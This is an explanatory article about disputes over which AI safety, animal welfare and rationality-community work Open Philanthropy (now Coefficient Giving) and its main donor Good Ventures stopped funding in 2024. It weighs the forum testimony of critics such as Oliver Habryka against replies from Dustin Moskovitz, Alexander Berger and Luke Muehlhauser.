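# Criticism from AI safety advocates of Open Philanthropy's limits on advocacy and political grants

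## Who decides on a grant, and who is complaining

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on where to give and arranges the grants. It is the largest philanthropic funder of both AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and AI governance, which deals with the laws, institutions and company practices that affect that risk. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana.

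Some people who share Open Philanthropy's worry about AI have complained for years about what it would not fund. Broadly, they think it readily funds research and training but is reluctant to fund political work. Their complaint differs from that of critics in the AI industry, who think the safety fears are overblown, and from an older complaint that Open Philanthropy gave too much weight to the risk of human extinction.

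Much of the argument took place in comment threads on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and many of the funder's early staff came from it.) So much of the evidence is testimony, often from people who had gained or lost funding through the decisions they described.

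### Investigating, recommending, paying

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017, *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*). The division of labour has stayed much the same since. Staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend a grant to a donor if they judge that its likely benefit compares well enough with other uses of the money. The donor then decides whether to fund it.

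For most of this history the donor was nearly always Good Ventures, which had no staff of its own to check Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Good Ventures reported that in 2023 it funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, including $155 million for GiveWell's charities and related grants. The foundation's grants in other areas of its own interest came to about $4 million, less than one per cent of the total.

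Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for a limited liability company that makes no grants itself. The money comes from several other bodies, including a public charity, a separate organisation that is allowed to lobby, the Good Ventures Foundation, and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders suggest where the money goes). The company's four board members are Tuna (the chair), Moskovitz, Alexander Berger (the chief executive), and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell. Before Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, its *Governance* also listed Tuna and Moskovitz as covering its operating costs.

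The adviser's biggest client therefore chaired its board and paid its bills. In the comments under Berger (2024), *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors, not from any formal control, and that he would be happy to leave the board. He seems right about formal control, since he and Tuna hold only two of the four seats. But that would have been little comfort to an applicant in 2024, because a donor who supplies most of the money can decide what gets funded without casting a vote.

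### Why "Open Philanthropy funded X" became ambiguous

As long as Good Ventures accepted nearly all of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, nobody needed to distinguish the adviser from the donor. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, conceded in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and that outsiders had fair reason to treat the two as one.

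This shorthand was harmless until June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work and said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. From then on, the staff could favour a project that their main donor would refuse.

That November Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about that work in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a forum post under his username. Oliver Habryka, one of the funder's most persistent critics, replied that people should stop using the phrase "OP is funding X". He said it used to mean that staff had referred a grant to Good Ventures, which almost never rejected one. If staff did not refer a grant, people could also assume that most of them did not think it was better than the grants they did refer. Habryka argued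 that people could no longer safely make either inference.

Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase and said his team was changing its usage. But he disputed Habryka's history, writing that staff had always disagreed about which grants to recommend and had never settled the matter by majority vote. Habryka answered that staff had told him otherwise until late 2023. Neither produced documents, so this part rests on their conflicting memories. Moskovitz wrote in the comments under Berger's post that he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much", which supports Habryka's narrower claim that Good Ventures seldom refused.

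Who made the decision matters most when a grant is refused, because outsiders can't tell the possible reasons apart. If a think tank applied in late 2024 and got nothing, the staff may have thought its plan weak or had no time that quarter. They may also have liked the plan but known that Good Ventures would not fund it, and passed it to another donor who turned it down. Muehlhauser wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why his organisation declined something were wrong. He also said that his colleagues working on global catastrophic risks (the heading under which Open Philanthropy put AI and pandemics) regularly advised more than twenty other philanthropists. Those donors declined most of the recommendations, but he said that in aggregate the recommendations often got the intended groups funded.

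How much the other donors could make up for depends partly on how much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka put that share at 95 per cent or more. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of his own team. Habryka then allowed that the share might be a good deal lower in AI governance, where he knew less about the funding, but offered to bet that it was more than 90 per cent across the whole organisation, excluding money that the other donors would have given anyway.

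Later figures allow a rough check of Habryka's estimate. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024. The growth that Berger (2026) reported for the following year in *2025 Letter from the CEO* implies a 2024 total of around $650 million, which would put Good Ventures' share at about 85 per cent. This raw share is lower than Habryka's, but his number discounted money that would have been given anyway, and nobody has published the data needed to apply that discount here. The overall share is also a poor guide to AI funding, because the outside donors' money had gone mostly to global health, according to a Chronicle of Philanthropy report at the time of the renaming.

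The new name, announced on 18 November 2025, was partly an attempt to end the confusion. At the same time, the organisation turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can join, though Good Ventures remains the biggest partner. The change also affects anyone checking the complaints against the record, because Coefficient Giving replaced its central database of grants with a set of featured grants for each fund.

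### How large the funder is

The best-known estimate of Good Ventures' share of AI safety funding comes from Todd (2024), *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about effective altruism, had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. He estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety, not counting spending by governments and companies, and that groups eligible for its money often got around 80 per cent of their funding from it. He showed no calculation for these estimates, which describe December 2024, about when most of the complaints were made.

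The totals have grown quickly since. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, its largest year, with more than $200 million of that from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, for the news site Semafor, that by September 2026 it was on track for $2 billion that year and had given away $7 billion in all. A single grant can now be very large by the field's standards. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million in November 2025.

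These totals cover everything the organisation does, including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing policy. In 2024 Muehlhauser said AI was a minority of the work. Smith expected the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to release a great deal of new philanthropic money, some of it through Coefficient Giving.

### Research, advocacy and lobbying

The complaints depend on distinctions between research, advocacy and lobbying that everyday speech blurs. In this dispute, research means work on which policy would be best, such as a paper comparing ways to license the largest AI models. Advocacy means trying to get a policy adopted or to change public opinion. Lobbying is advocacy addressed to lawmakers about specific legislation.

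The IRS, the US federal tax authority, defines lobbying as attempting to influence legislation. Legislation includes ballot measures and bills in Congress, state legislatures and local councils, but not actions by executive agencies, courts or administrative bodies. Asking a senator to vote for an AI bill and asking the Commerce Department to tighten a rule on chip exports are both advocacy, but only the first is lobbying. Holding educational meetings on a policy question is not lobbying either.

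Two kinds of nonprofit matter here, both named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity, the form that most think tanks and research groups choose. Donors can deduct their gifts to it from taxable income. In return, it must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of its activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). No fixed percentage defines "substantial" under this test. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including the money spent and the hours that paid staff and volunteers put in. A charity that lobbies too much in any one year can lose its exemption and owe tax on all its income.

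Donors to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the organisation may lobby as its sole or primary activity, according to the IRS. Groups that want both deductible donations and more freedom to lobby often set up a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, has a separate Action Fund for its political work. Open Philanthropy also paid some of its grants through its own Action Fund, which gave it a way to support lobbying, although people disagree about how much the law limited its choices in practice.

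### The people in the dispute

Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. It lost Open Philanthropy's support, so he has both close knowledge of the funder and a grievance against it. He argued at length in the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Open Philanthropy had been stifled by its main donor's worries about public relations. Jason Green-Lowe headed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that pressed Congress for binding safety rules on advanced AI. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which organises protests and other public pressure to halt the development of more powerful systems. Michael Dickens is a donor and writer who publishes his reasoning about where to give. He was choosing among the same groups as Open Philanthropy, with far less money.

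Three people gave most of the replies to the critics. Berger, chief executive since 2023, arrived more than a decade ago to research global public health and told Smith he was at first a little sceptical of the attention to AI. Muehlhauser joined in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. He had the whole portfolio that the critics were arguing about until July 2026, when Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology, took over US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser kept AI governance and international policy.

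Moskovitz responded himself and acknowledged that many of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with him. His comments from June 2024 are the most direct evidence of the donor's own reasons, but they need to be attributed carefully. He later deleted his forum account, so they now appear without his name, and *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a forum post introducing the podcast, warns that not every anonymous comment in the thread is his. Usually the replies identify him by name.

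The critics do not all make the same complaint, and some would reject parts of one another's. There are four:

- The funder kept its distance from pause campaigns, meaning organised public pressure for a halt to the training of the most advanced AI systems.
- Its money discouraged people from openly criticising the companies that build those systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.
- It closed off funding to right-of-center policy groups, whose staff, ideas and contacts are mainly conservative or Republican.
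- It spent heavily on research into AI policy and left the lobbying needed to turn that research into law short of money.

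## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

On 14 June 2024 Alexander Berger posted a statement from Good Ventures on the Effective Altruism Forum. The foundation still expected to give more through Open Philanthropy in the areas it already supported. But it would exit "a handful of sub-causes", meaning kinds of work within its larger programmes, and by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. No whole programme would close, and the foundation had already told the grantees who would lose funding.

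Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched it too thin. It said the decision was not a judgement on the grantees' work, and that it was very likely "leaving significant opportunities for impact on the table". A reply under Berger's post said the farm animal welfare budget would not change, so money Good Ventures stopped spending on shrimp, for example, would go to other farm animals.

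Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, warned that his staff would set a higher bar for grants that used up Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka replied in the comments that staff could no longer make "a non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and called the change huge. Berger accepted "non-trivial" and said that "huge" was a judgement call. The 5 per cent was a share of money, so the sub-causes could still include a larger share of the grants staff thought were best.

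### Piecing the list together

Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes or groups that had lost funding. Five months later, in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Tremlett (2024) asked the groups to come forward, and several did.

Berger's post named only research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. A commenter on the post listed the areas they knew Good Ventures had stopped funding, most of which concerned animals, and thought the animal part of the list was nearly complete. That December, Todd sorted the areas into categories, which he said were his own. Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds and carries out research on wild animal welfare, described its lost funding in an appeal for donations, as did Habryka's Lightcone in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*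 (2024). Habryka also had an informal list of the areas, based partly on conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff.

The table combines these accounts. The "rationality community" listed there formed around LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. Many of its members worried about AI long before the subject was popular.

| Kind of work | Who named it | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of wild animals | Wild Animal Initiative; the commenter | Documented |
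| Welfare of invertebrates, including farmed shrimp and insects | The commenter; several grantees in Tremlett's thread | Near certain, as the grantees agree |
| Digital minds | Berger; Todd; the commenter | Documented, though as a new area that Good Ventures declined to enter |
| The rationality community | Lightcone; Todd; Habryka | Near certain, as Moskovitz defended the decision |
| Outreach to high-school students | Todd; a grantee in Tremlett's thread | The funding stopped, but it is unclear who decided |
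| Republican-leaning think tanks | Todd; Habryka | Disputed in 2024; a later update from Berger supports some restriction |
| Research on humanity's long-run future, including how to regulate explosive economic growth | Todd; Habryka | Partly supported by the same update |
| Gene editing | The commenter, who was unsure about humans; Habryka, who meant humans | Informal claims only |

Wild animal welfare is the best documented of the areas Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2024) has a copy of the record for a $200,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in July 2024 and labelled an "exit grant".

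Berger described digital minds as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore, so it fell under the promise not to take on new causes and was not strictly an exit. Some existing work may still have suffered. Kieran Greig of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies both animal welfare and digital minds, thought the change had cost his group significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. Good Ventures reopened the area in October 2025.

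It is unclear whether Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding high-school outreach. Todd listed it among the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding. Jamie Harris, who runs Leaf, a programme for students, wrote in Tremlett's thread that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building aimed at high-school students or minors, but he didn't attribute the policy to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, as an adviser, could have dropped the area for its own reasons.

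Todd separately listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, for other reasons. Foundations cannot give to political campaigns, some think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and some projects fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar.

### Small for the donor, large for the field

An exit that is a small share of a donor's giving can be a large share of a recipient's funding. A hypothetical donor gives away $400 million a year, split equally among four focus areas. In each of two areas, it stops funding three sub-causes that had each received $3 million a year from it. The cuts total $18 million a year, or 4.5 per cent of the donor's giving, and each of the two areas loses 9 per cent of its budget. Both percentages are within the limits that Good Ventures announced. But if each sub-cause had only $5 million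 a year from all sources, it would lose 60 per cent of its funding.

Open Philanthropy had been giving Wild Animal Initiative about $2 million a year, roughly half its budget. The $2 million was about a third of one per cent of what Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023.

The 5 per cent figure also described existing grants, so it left out growth that people had been counting on. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy to maintain or slightly increase its support, give more to the New York University programme, and start funding a few new projects, perhaps including a trial of birth control for city rats. Refusing to enter a new area such as digital minds likewise adds almost nothing to a figure based on last year's spending, however much the area might have received later.

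Todd made the best attempt to measure the effect on AI safety. He guessed that many of the groups on his two lists could access only about 25 per cent of the available philanthropic money. He also estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, meaning a project had to look that much more cost-effective to win a grant. The fund gave out over $19 million in that round, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but Todd thought this still left gaps.

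These are rough numbers from someone who had just helped make the decisions. If groups without access to Good Ventures could reach only a quarter of the money, Good Ventures controlled about three-quarters of it, which is at the high end of Todd's "more than half". His estimate covers both lists, so it doesn't measure the effect of the 2024 exits alone.

### Exit or exclusion by association

Good Ventures described its decision as an exit, meaning that it would stop funding certain kinds of work. Habryka thought this was misleading. He described Good Ventures as refusing some groups any funding because of their ties to certain ideas or people, even for work it would otherwise support.

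The difference matters most for a group that does several things. Suppose a research group has one project on shrimp welfare and another on malaria. If its donor exits shrimp welfare, the group loses the shrimp grant but can still apply for malaria funding. If the donor practises exclusion by association, the group loses both grants. It then has a reason to drop the shrimp project even if somebody else offers to pay for it, because keeping it would mean losing the malaria grant.

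Habryka told Moskovitz in the forum thread that the policy looked like "more of a blacklist than a simple redirecting of resources". The answer was that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to cut back the areas causing problems, since the donor couldn't know all the grantees. It is now unsigned, but the reply directly below it thanks "Dustin" for being so candid, and a saved copy of Moskovitz's forum profile shows other comments from the same exchange under his name.

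Moskovitz defended the policy's bluntness rather than denying it. He had taken the word "blacklist" as an accusation of lying about what Good Ventures was doing. Habryka replied that the announcement could have been clearer about this part of the policy, but he would not call it lying.

Nobody has published the exact rule. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* described it as a bar on funding groups that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even where that was a fraction of a group's work and there was a strong case for the rest. The appeal added that the boundaries were confusing and seemed to be still under discussion. Habryka wrote elsewhere that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the blacklist description to him in private conversations, with occasional exceptions where the unwelcome work was a really small part of what a group did.

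Lightcone isn't a very good test of the charge, because a donor who had simply decided to stop funding the rationality community's institutions would have dropped it too. Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California, that hosts many of the community's events, though Habryka could fairly say that thousands of people working on AI safety used what Lightcone built. The summer camps on Habryka's list aren't a very good test either, because they taught reasoning skills to teenagers and so fell within two of the areas in the table.

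Rethink Priorities is more like the group with shrimp and malaria projects, since it worked on invertebrates, wild animals and digital minds as well as global health. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* announced that Open Philanthropy would match unrestricted donations to the global health work, up to $400,000. That is how an exit should work, with the unwanted projects losing support and the rest staying eligible. The match isn't conclusive evidence, since Open Philanthropy may have used another donor's money, and Good Ventures had by then reopened funding for digital minds. Still, the animal groups that publicly described their losses complained of losing money for particular work, and none reported that Good Ventures had refused to fund their other work.

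Good Ventures most likely treated the areas differently. In animal welfare, it seems to have made an ordinary exit. In the rationality community, it excluded people and institutions as well as projects, which is much closer to what Habryka alleged.

### The groups on Habryka's list

Later in 2024, Habryka wrote that he doubted Open Philanthropy still wanted to fund any organisation he had been excited about in the past. He labelled the comment, which another user reposted in Tremlett's thread, as speculation, but said he was quite confident of the broad trends.

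His list of groups that could not get funding included:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser's former employer
- the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had closed by then and to which Open Philanthropy had given £13.3 million in 2018
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning
- SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented high-school students
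- the Long-Term Future Fund, where Habryka himself helped choose the grants
- Lightcone

He added any work on enhancing human intelligence and most of the policy work he was excited about. He also guessed that Redwood Research would be turned down, though he was "quite uncertain". He named thirteen people he credited with creating or shaping AI safety or the rationality community, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As far as he could tell, none of them could get Open Philanthropy funding any longer.

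Habryka then amended the comment several times, which narrowed its claim considerably. He had meant "unable to get funding" to refer to funding for the work that the person thought most important. Many of the people he named could presumably have got a grant for something else. The amended claim is much more about the donor's influence over what people work on than about a ban on individuals.

He had also listed the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had a conflict of interest with a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, and Habryka explained that the center and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money for that reason. He thought Christiano could very likely get funding if he wanted it, and he accepted the researcher Carl Shulman as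 at least one counterexample. Another AI safety researcher objected that many of the field's early figures, himself included, now worked for AI companies or governments and didn't need grants.

Habryka also named two groups he liked that Open Philanthropy had funded fairly recently, FAR AI and AI Impacts. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the funding for AI Impacts ended, because the group wanted to think about AI sentience and Open Philanthropy could not fund organisations that did. Such a cut would be the clearest case of exclusion by association on the list, but he was making a prediction and gave no sign that the group had lost a grant.

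His guess about Redwood can now be checked against the large grant it received in November 2025. Any obstacle to funding it in 2024 was gone within about a year. The list is a well-connected critic's impression of one moment. It is good evidence that people close to the funder thought it was narrowing what it would fund, but weak evidence about any particular name on the list.

### What happened to the grantees

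The animal groups found a replacement funder fairly quickly. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, made a non-binding commitment to support, through the end of 2026, all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. How much each group benefited depended on when its last grant ran out. Wild Animal Initiative reported that the New York University programme would get about another year and a half of funding, at around $200,000 a year. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80 to 90 per cent of its money, gained about one year of funding.

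Wild Animal Initiative gained only six months of funding, worth about $1 million, because Open Philanthropy honoured a $6 million grant that ran until June 2026. In 2024 the charity thought it would probably have to cut its budget of about $4 million by 40 per cent, mostly by giving less to outside researchers. The cut turned out much smaller, and it put its 2025 budget at $3.77 million. Late that year it was $267,000 short of a $4.1 million target for 2026. It still described its long-term outlook as unclear, and it had been clear from the start that a single new donor with no record in the field could replace the money but not provide the same security.

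The wider field was still seeking funding in 2026. Rethink Priorities' *Five wild animal welfare organizations estimate USD3.8M* collected the groups' estimates of how much more money they could use in 2027.

Greig wrote in November 2024 that Good Ventures' money for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous eighteen months. Wild Animal Initiative, however, understood that Rethink Priorities' wild animal programme had not been receiving Open Philanthropy's money. The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. About a year later, the Animal Welfare Fund's *Payout recommendations from July to December 2025* included a grant for someone to lead Rethink Priorities' work on shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals.

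The Arthropoda Foundation, which formed to help insect-welfare scientists whom Open Philanthropy had funded, had not replaced all the lost money by November 2024. Harris said Leaf was short of funds partly because of the policy on high-school students, and he knew of no donor who had stepped in.

Lightcone's losses are the best known, but they are the hardest to attribute to the June announcement because Open Philanthropy had started to withdraw a year earlier. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records two grants worth $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. The 2024 decision ruled out renewing the larger part.

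Lightcone had also lost the support of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Lightcone returned about half of the money the fund had given it and spent another 15 per cent of that money on legal fees. In 2023, when most of these changes began, it cut its annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and McCaleb each gave it $1 million that year. Those gifts helped Lightcone survive, but they came before Good Ventures announced anything.

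That left the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the only one of Lightcone's three big funders still giving. About half of the fund's grant recommenders usually had to recuse themselves because of their ties to Lightcone, and half of any money recommended for Lightcone would go towards an advance it had used to settle with the FTX estate. Lightcone very roughly estimated that it could count on a sixth of the funding it had in 2022.

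Lightcone argued that none of this reflected doubts about its work, and a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey provided some evidence for that. The survey asked people doing what Open Philanthropy considered good work in its priority areas what had helped them get there. According to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, each unit of impact had cost $9 at SPARC and $46 at LessWrong, compared with $88 at the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. The survey was only one of many inputs to grant decisions, and the SPARC figure ignored the value of volunteers' time. But the two cheapest projects in the table were on Habryka's later list of groups that could no longer get funding.

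Lightcone was still operating at the end of 2025, when Habryka asked readers for about $2 million to get it through the next year (*Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, 2025).

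## Reputation and attention as reasons to decline a grant

Good Ventures said it had withdrawn because it was stretched too thin, but some readers did not believe it. One asked why research on digital minds should take up more of the donors' time than technical work on AI safety. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work and had strong views about anything weird enough to hurt their public standing.

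Moskovitz replied in the same thread that he thought all the dropped work was valuable, at least in expectation. He accepted the guess about reputation, but added that the costs fell on the effective altruism movement as well as on him and his wife. He later took part of this comment back, saying that readers had misunderstood what he meant to affirm. His other replies contain a fuller argument, which runs roughly like this:

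1. Every grant costs the donor energy, attention, stress and political influence as well as money.
2. A very rich donor runs out of these things before running out of money.
3. People blame the donor, and the wider movement, for what grantees do, even if somebody else chose the grantee.
4. So a donor should drop work that causes a lot of trouble and that he only weakly believes in, and hope that someone keener will pay for it.

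Two of his own causes show how the last step works. His national political work in the 2024 election year made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and put up with the stress. By contrast, after long thought, he was still not convinced that insect welfare deserved effort that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. The cause did not need much money, so he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

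The small size of the dropped grants supports his argument. If New York University's $200,000 exit grant took as much effort to understand and defend as Redwood Research's $36 million, it would have used 180 times as much attention per dollar. The dropped work could therefore have taken a much larger share of the owners' attention than of their money, though nobody outside the foundation can check whether it did.

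Moskovitz supported the third premise with an example from San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures' money went to a group that later supported the city's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, and a public statement setting out the facts helped only a little. Moskovitz had also once proposed giving an independent organisation a large endowment, so that it would be held responsible for any unusual grants. His team told him that critics would not accept the distinction, and he came to agree.

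### Four reasons that get mixed up

A donor may turn down a project because he disagrees with it, lacks the time to deal with it, fears what it will do to his reputation, or doesn't want to answer for something he does not endorse. These reasons differ in what would change his mind. Good arguments might overcome disagreement, an adviser he trusts would save him time, and a second donor might take on some of the reputational risk. None of these would do much to persuade a donor who simply doesn't want to be responsible for the work.

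Moskovitz's objection to funding work on digital minds was closer to a worry about reputation than his objection to insect welfare, which was mostly a disagreement about priorities. In the comment he partly withdrew, he wrote that the subject made people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, though he saw that as only one of many routes to catastrophe. He later clarified that he did care morally about digital minds and was not arguing against the research. He wanted a funder who would also do the intellectual and public relations work, since he was already fully occupied with AI safety.

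Lack of time only partly explains the declined grants, since Moskovitz's attention was scarce partly because he had stopped delegating. Open Philanthropy existed so that its donors would not have to examine every grant. Habryka made this point when he asked Moskovitz to let the staff judge whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk. Moskovitz answered that he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust people by default, and that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. He had first tried to remove only the grants that caused problems, but he had not been able to predict which ones would from his impressions when they were made.

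Responsibility seems to have mattered most in the case of the rationality community. Moskovitz complained that the community had turned openness into a purity test, welcoming people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one true, contrarian view. He no longer wanted to be responsible for it, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, who admitted to knowing little of the background, went further and argued that the main reason was moral. On this account, Moskovitz objected to views about race that the commenter associated with the community, and people in these disputes talk about reputation to avoid an endless argument about racism. Moskovitz's remarks about fringe opinions are compatible with this reading, but he never stated it so plainly.

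One forum user had suggested a milder explanation, that Moskovitz just thought it wrong to keep paying for things he did not endorse. Habryka thought Moskovitz was instead weighing the social and political capital that each such grant would use up. Moskovitz replied that endorsement was part of it. He said he spent energy on nearly every cause he funded and found this harder when he lacked conviction. Because several reasons contributed, it is hard to say that any one was decisive.

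In the April 2025 podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. One listener collected Moskovitz's comments to show that he had repeatedly called this framing too narrow. Another replied that Moskovitz had confirmed its main points. The quotations alone are not enough to choose between these readings, since Moskovitz counted reputation among his reasons but denied that it was the only one.

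### Was the dropped work the troublesome work?

In June 2024 a forum user wrote that most of the bad press about effective altruism over the previous year was about work that Good Ventures would continue to fund, especially on AI risk. The only possible exception the user could think of was Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that an effective altruist organisation had bought as a conference venue with Open Philanthropy's money. If that is right, the cuts removed very little of what journalists had criticised.

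Moskovitz agreed that there would still be a lot of negative attention, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. He also explained that the "attack surface" he had written about reducing referred to attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate every boundary he drew. Press coverage is therefore a poor measure of the attacks he meant. *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, an earlier essay about Open Philanthropy's approach, had already described public discussion as having fewer benefits and greater drawbacks than its author once believed.

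If the withdrawal was meant to reduce arguments with effective altruists, it failed at first. Berger's announcement drew 143 comments, and Moskovitz spent hours answering them. Habryka warned him that giving way would make his life more unpleasant in the long run, because it showed people that threats to his reputation worked. He also thought Moskovitz was wrong to feel obliged to defend everything he funded. Habryka wrote that billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves, and people accept it. But grantees, unlike yachts, express opinions, and Moskovitz had seen in the San Francisco episode that people hold donors responsible for their grantees.

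Habryka's larger objection was that the unusual ideas had brought in money and people. He named three other donors, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and argued that much of their giving came from an interest in the sort of work Good Ventures was dropping. His examples were the Future of Humanity Institute, LessWrong, and research on wild animals and the far future. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for some of this work, and a funder that cut it to protect the movement might shrink the movement instead.

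Moskovitz found it hard to believe that the three would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He saw no good way to settle the question. McCaleb's Navigation Fund later stepped in to support the animal groups, and evidently did not find their work off-putting, which slightly supports Habryka's view. But this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's earlier grants had attracted McCaleb, and nobody can count how many donors were put off by work on shrimp and digital minds.

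Animal welfare offers a better test of how long reputational harm lasts. A commenter who worked on the subject argued that other animal groups were already pursuing campaigns for caged hens and meat substitutes, and that effective altruists' own contributions, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, had depended on a willingness to look strange. The commenter also thought that Wild Animal Initiative had grown out of ideas that were very risky for public relations, but that most outsiders now saw it as an ordinary scientific research group. If so, a donor who judges a field by how it looks in its first years will overestimate the reputational harm of supporting it later.

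### Safe and obviously safe

Habryka's main claim in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* was about grants Moskovitz never saw, rather than those he had looked at and disliked. He said Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so even a good project that carried little risk to the donor's reputation could be funded only if the low risk was obvious in advance.

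A hypothetical example shows why that would rule out more grants than the donor wants. Suppose a staff member gains one point for recommending a good grant that the donor is happy with, and loses nine points of the donor's trust for one that embarrasses him. If *p* is the chance that the donor will be happy, recommending the grant makes sense only when *p* is greater than 9(1 − *p*), or above 90 per cent. The staff member would therefore not recommend a grant with an 80 per cent chance of being fine. If staff could ask the donor, four out of five such grants would go ahead.

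The hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, warned that the podcast was one-sided and said that nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about it. Open Philanthropy turned down an invitation to record its own episode and sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Later, in October 2025, Berger wrote that his staff wanted to hear about the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures, and expected to be able to find money for them.

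Berger's answer is good to the extent that staff have somewhere else to send a project. It was weaker in 2024, when he warned that they would face tighter limits on what they could fund. Moskovitz also conceded part of Habryka's point. He did not work in Open Philanthropy's office, and he trusted Habryka's account of how its staff felt over his own. He accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and promised to reduce it if he could.

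This is enough to believe that staff became more cautious than Moskovitz wanted. The number of grants they held back is unknown, because unproposed grants leave no record. Removing the donor's limits would not have satisfied Habryka. He commented under the podcast that he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even apart from Good Ventures, though he was much less confident of that.

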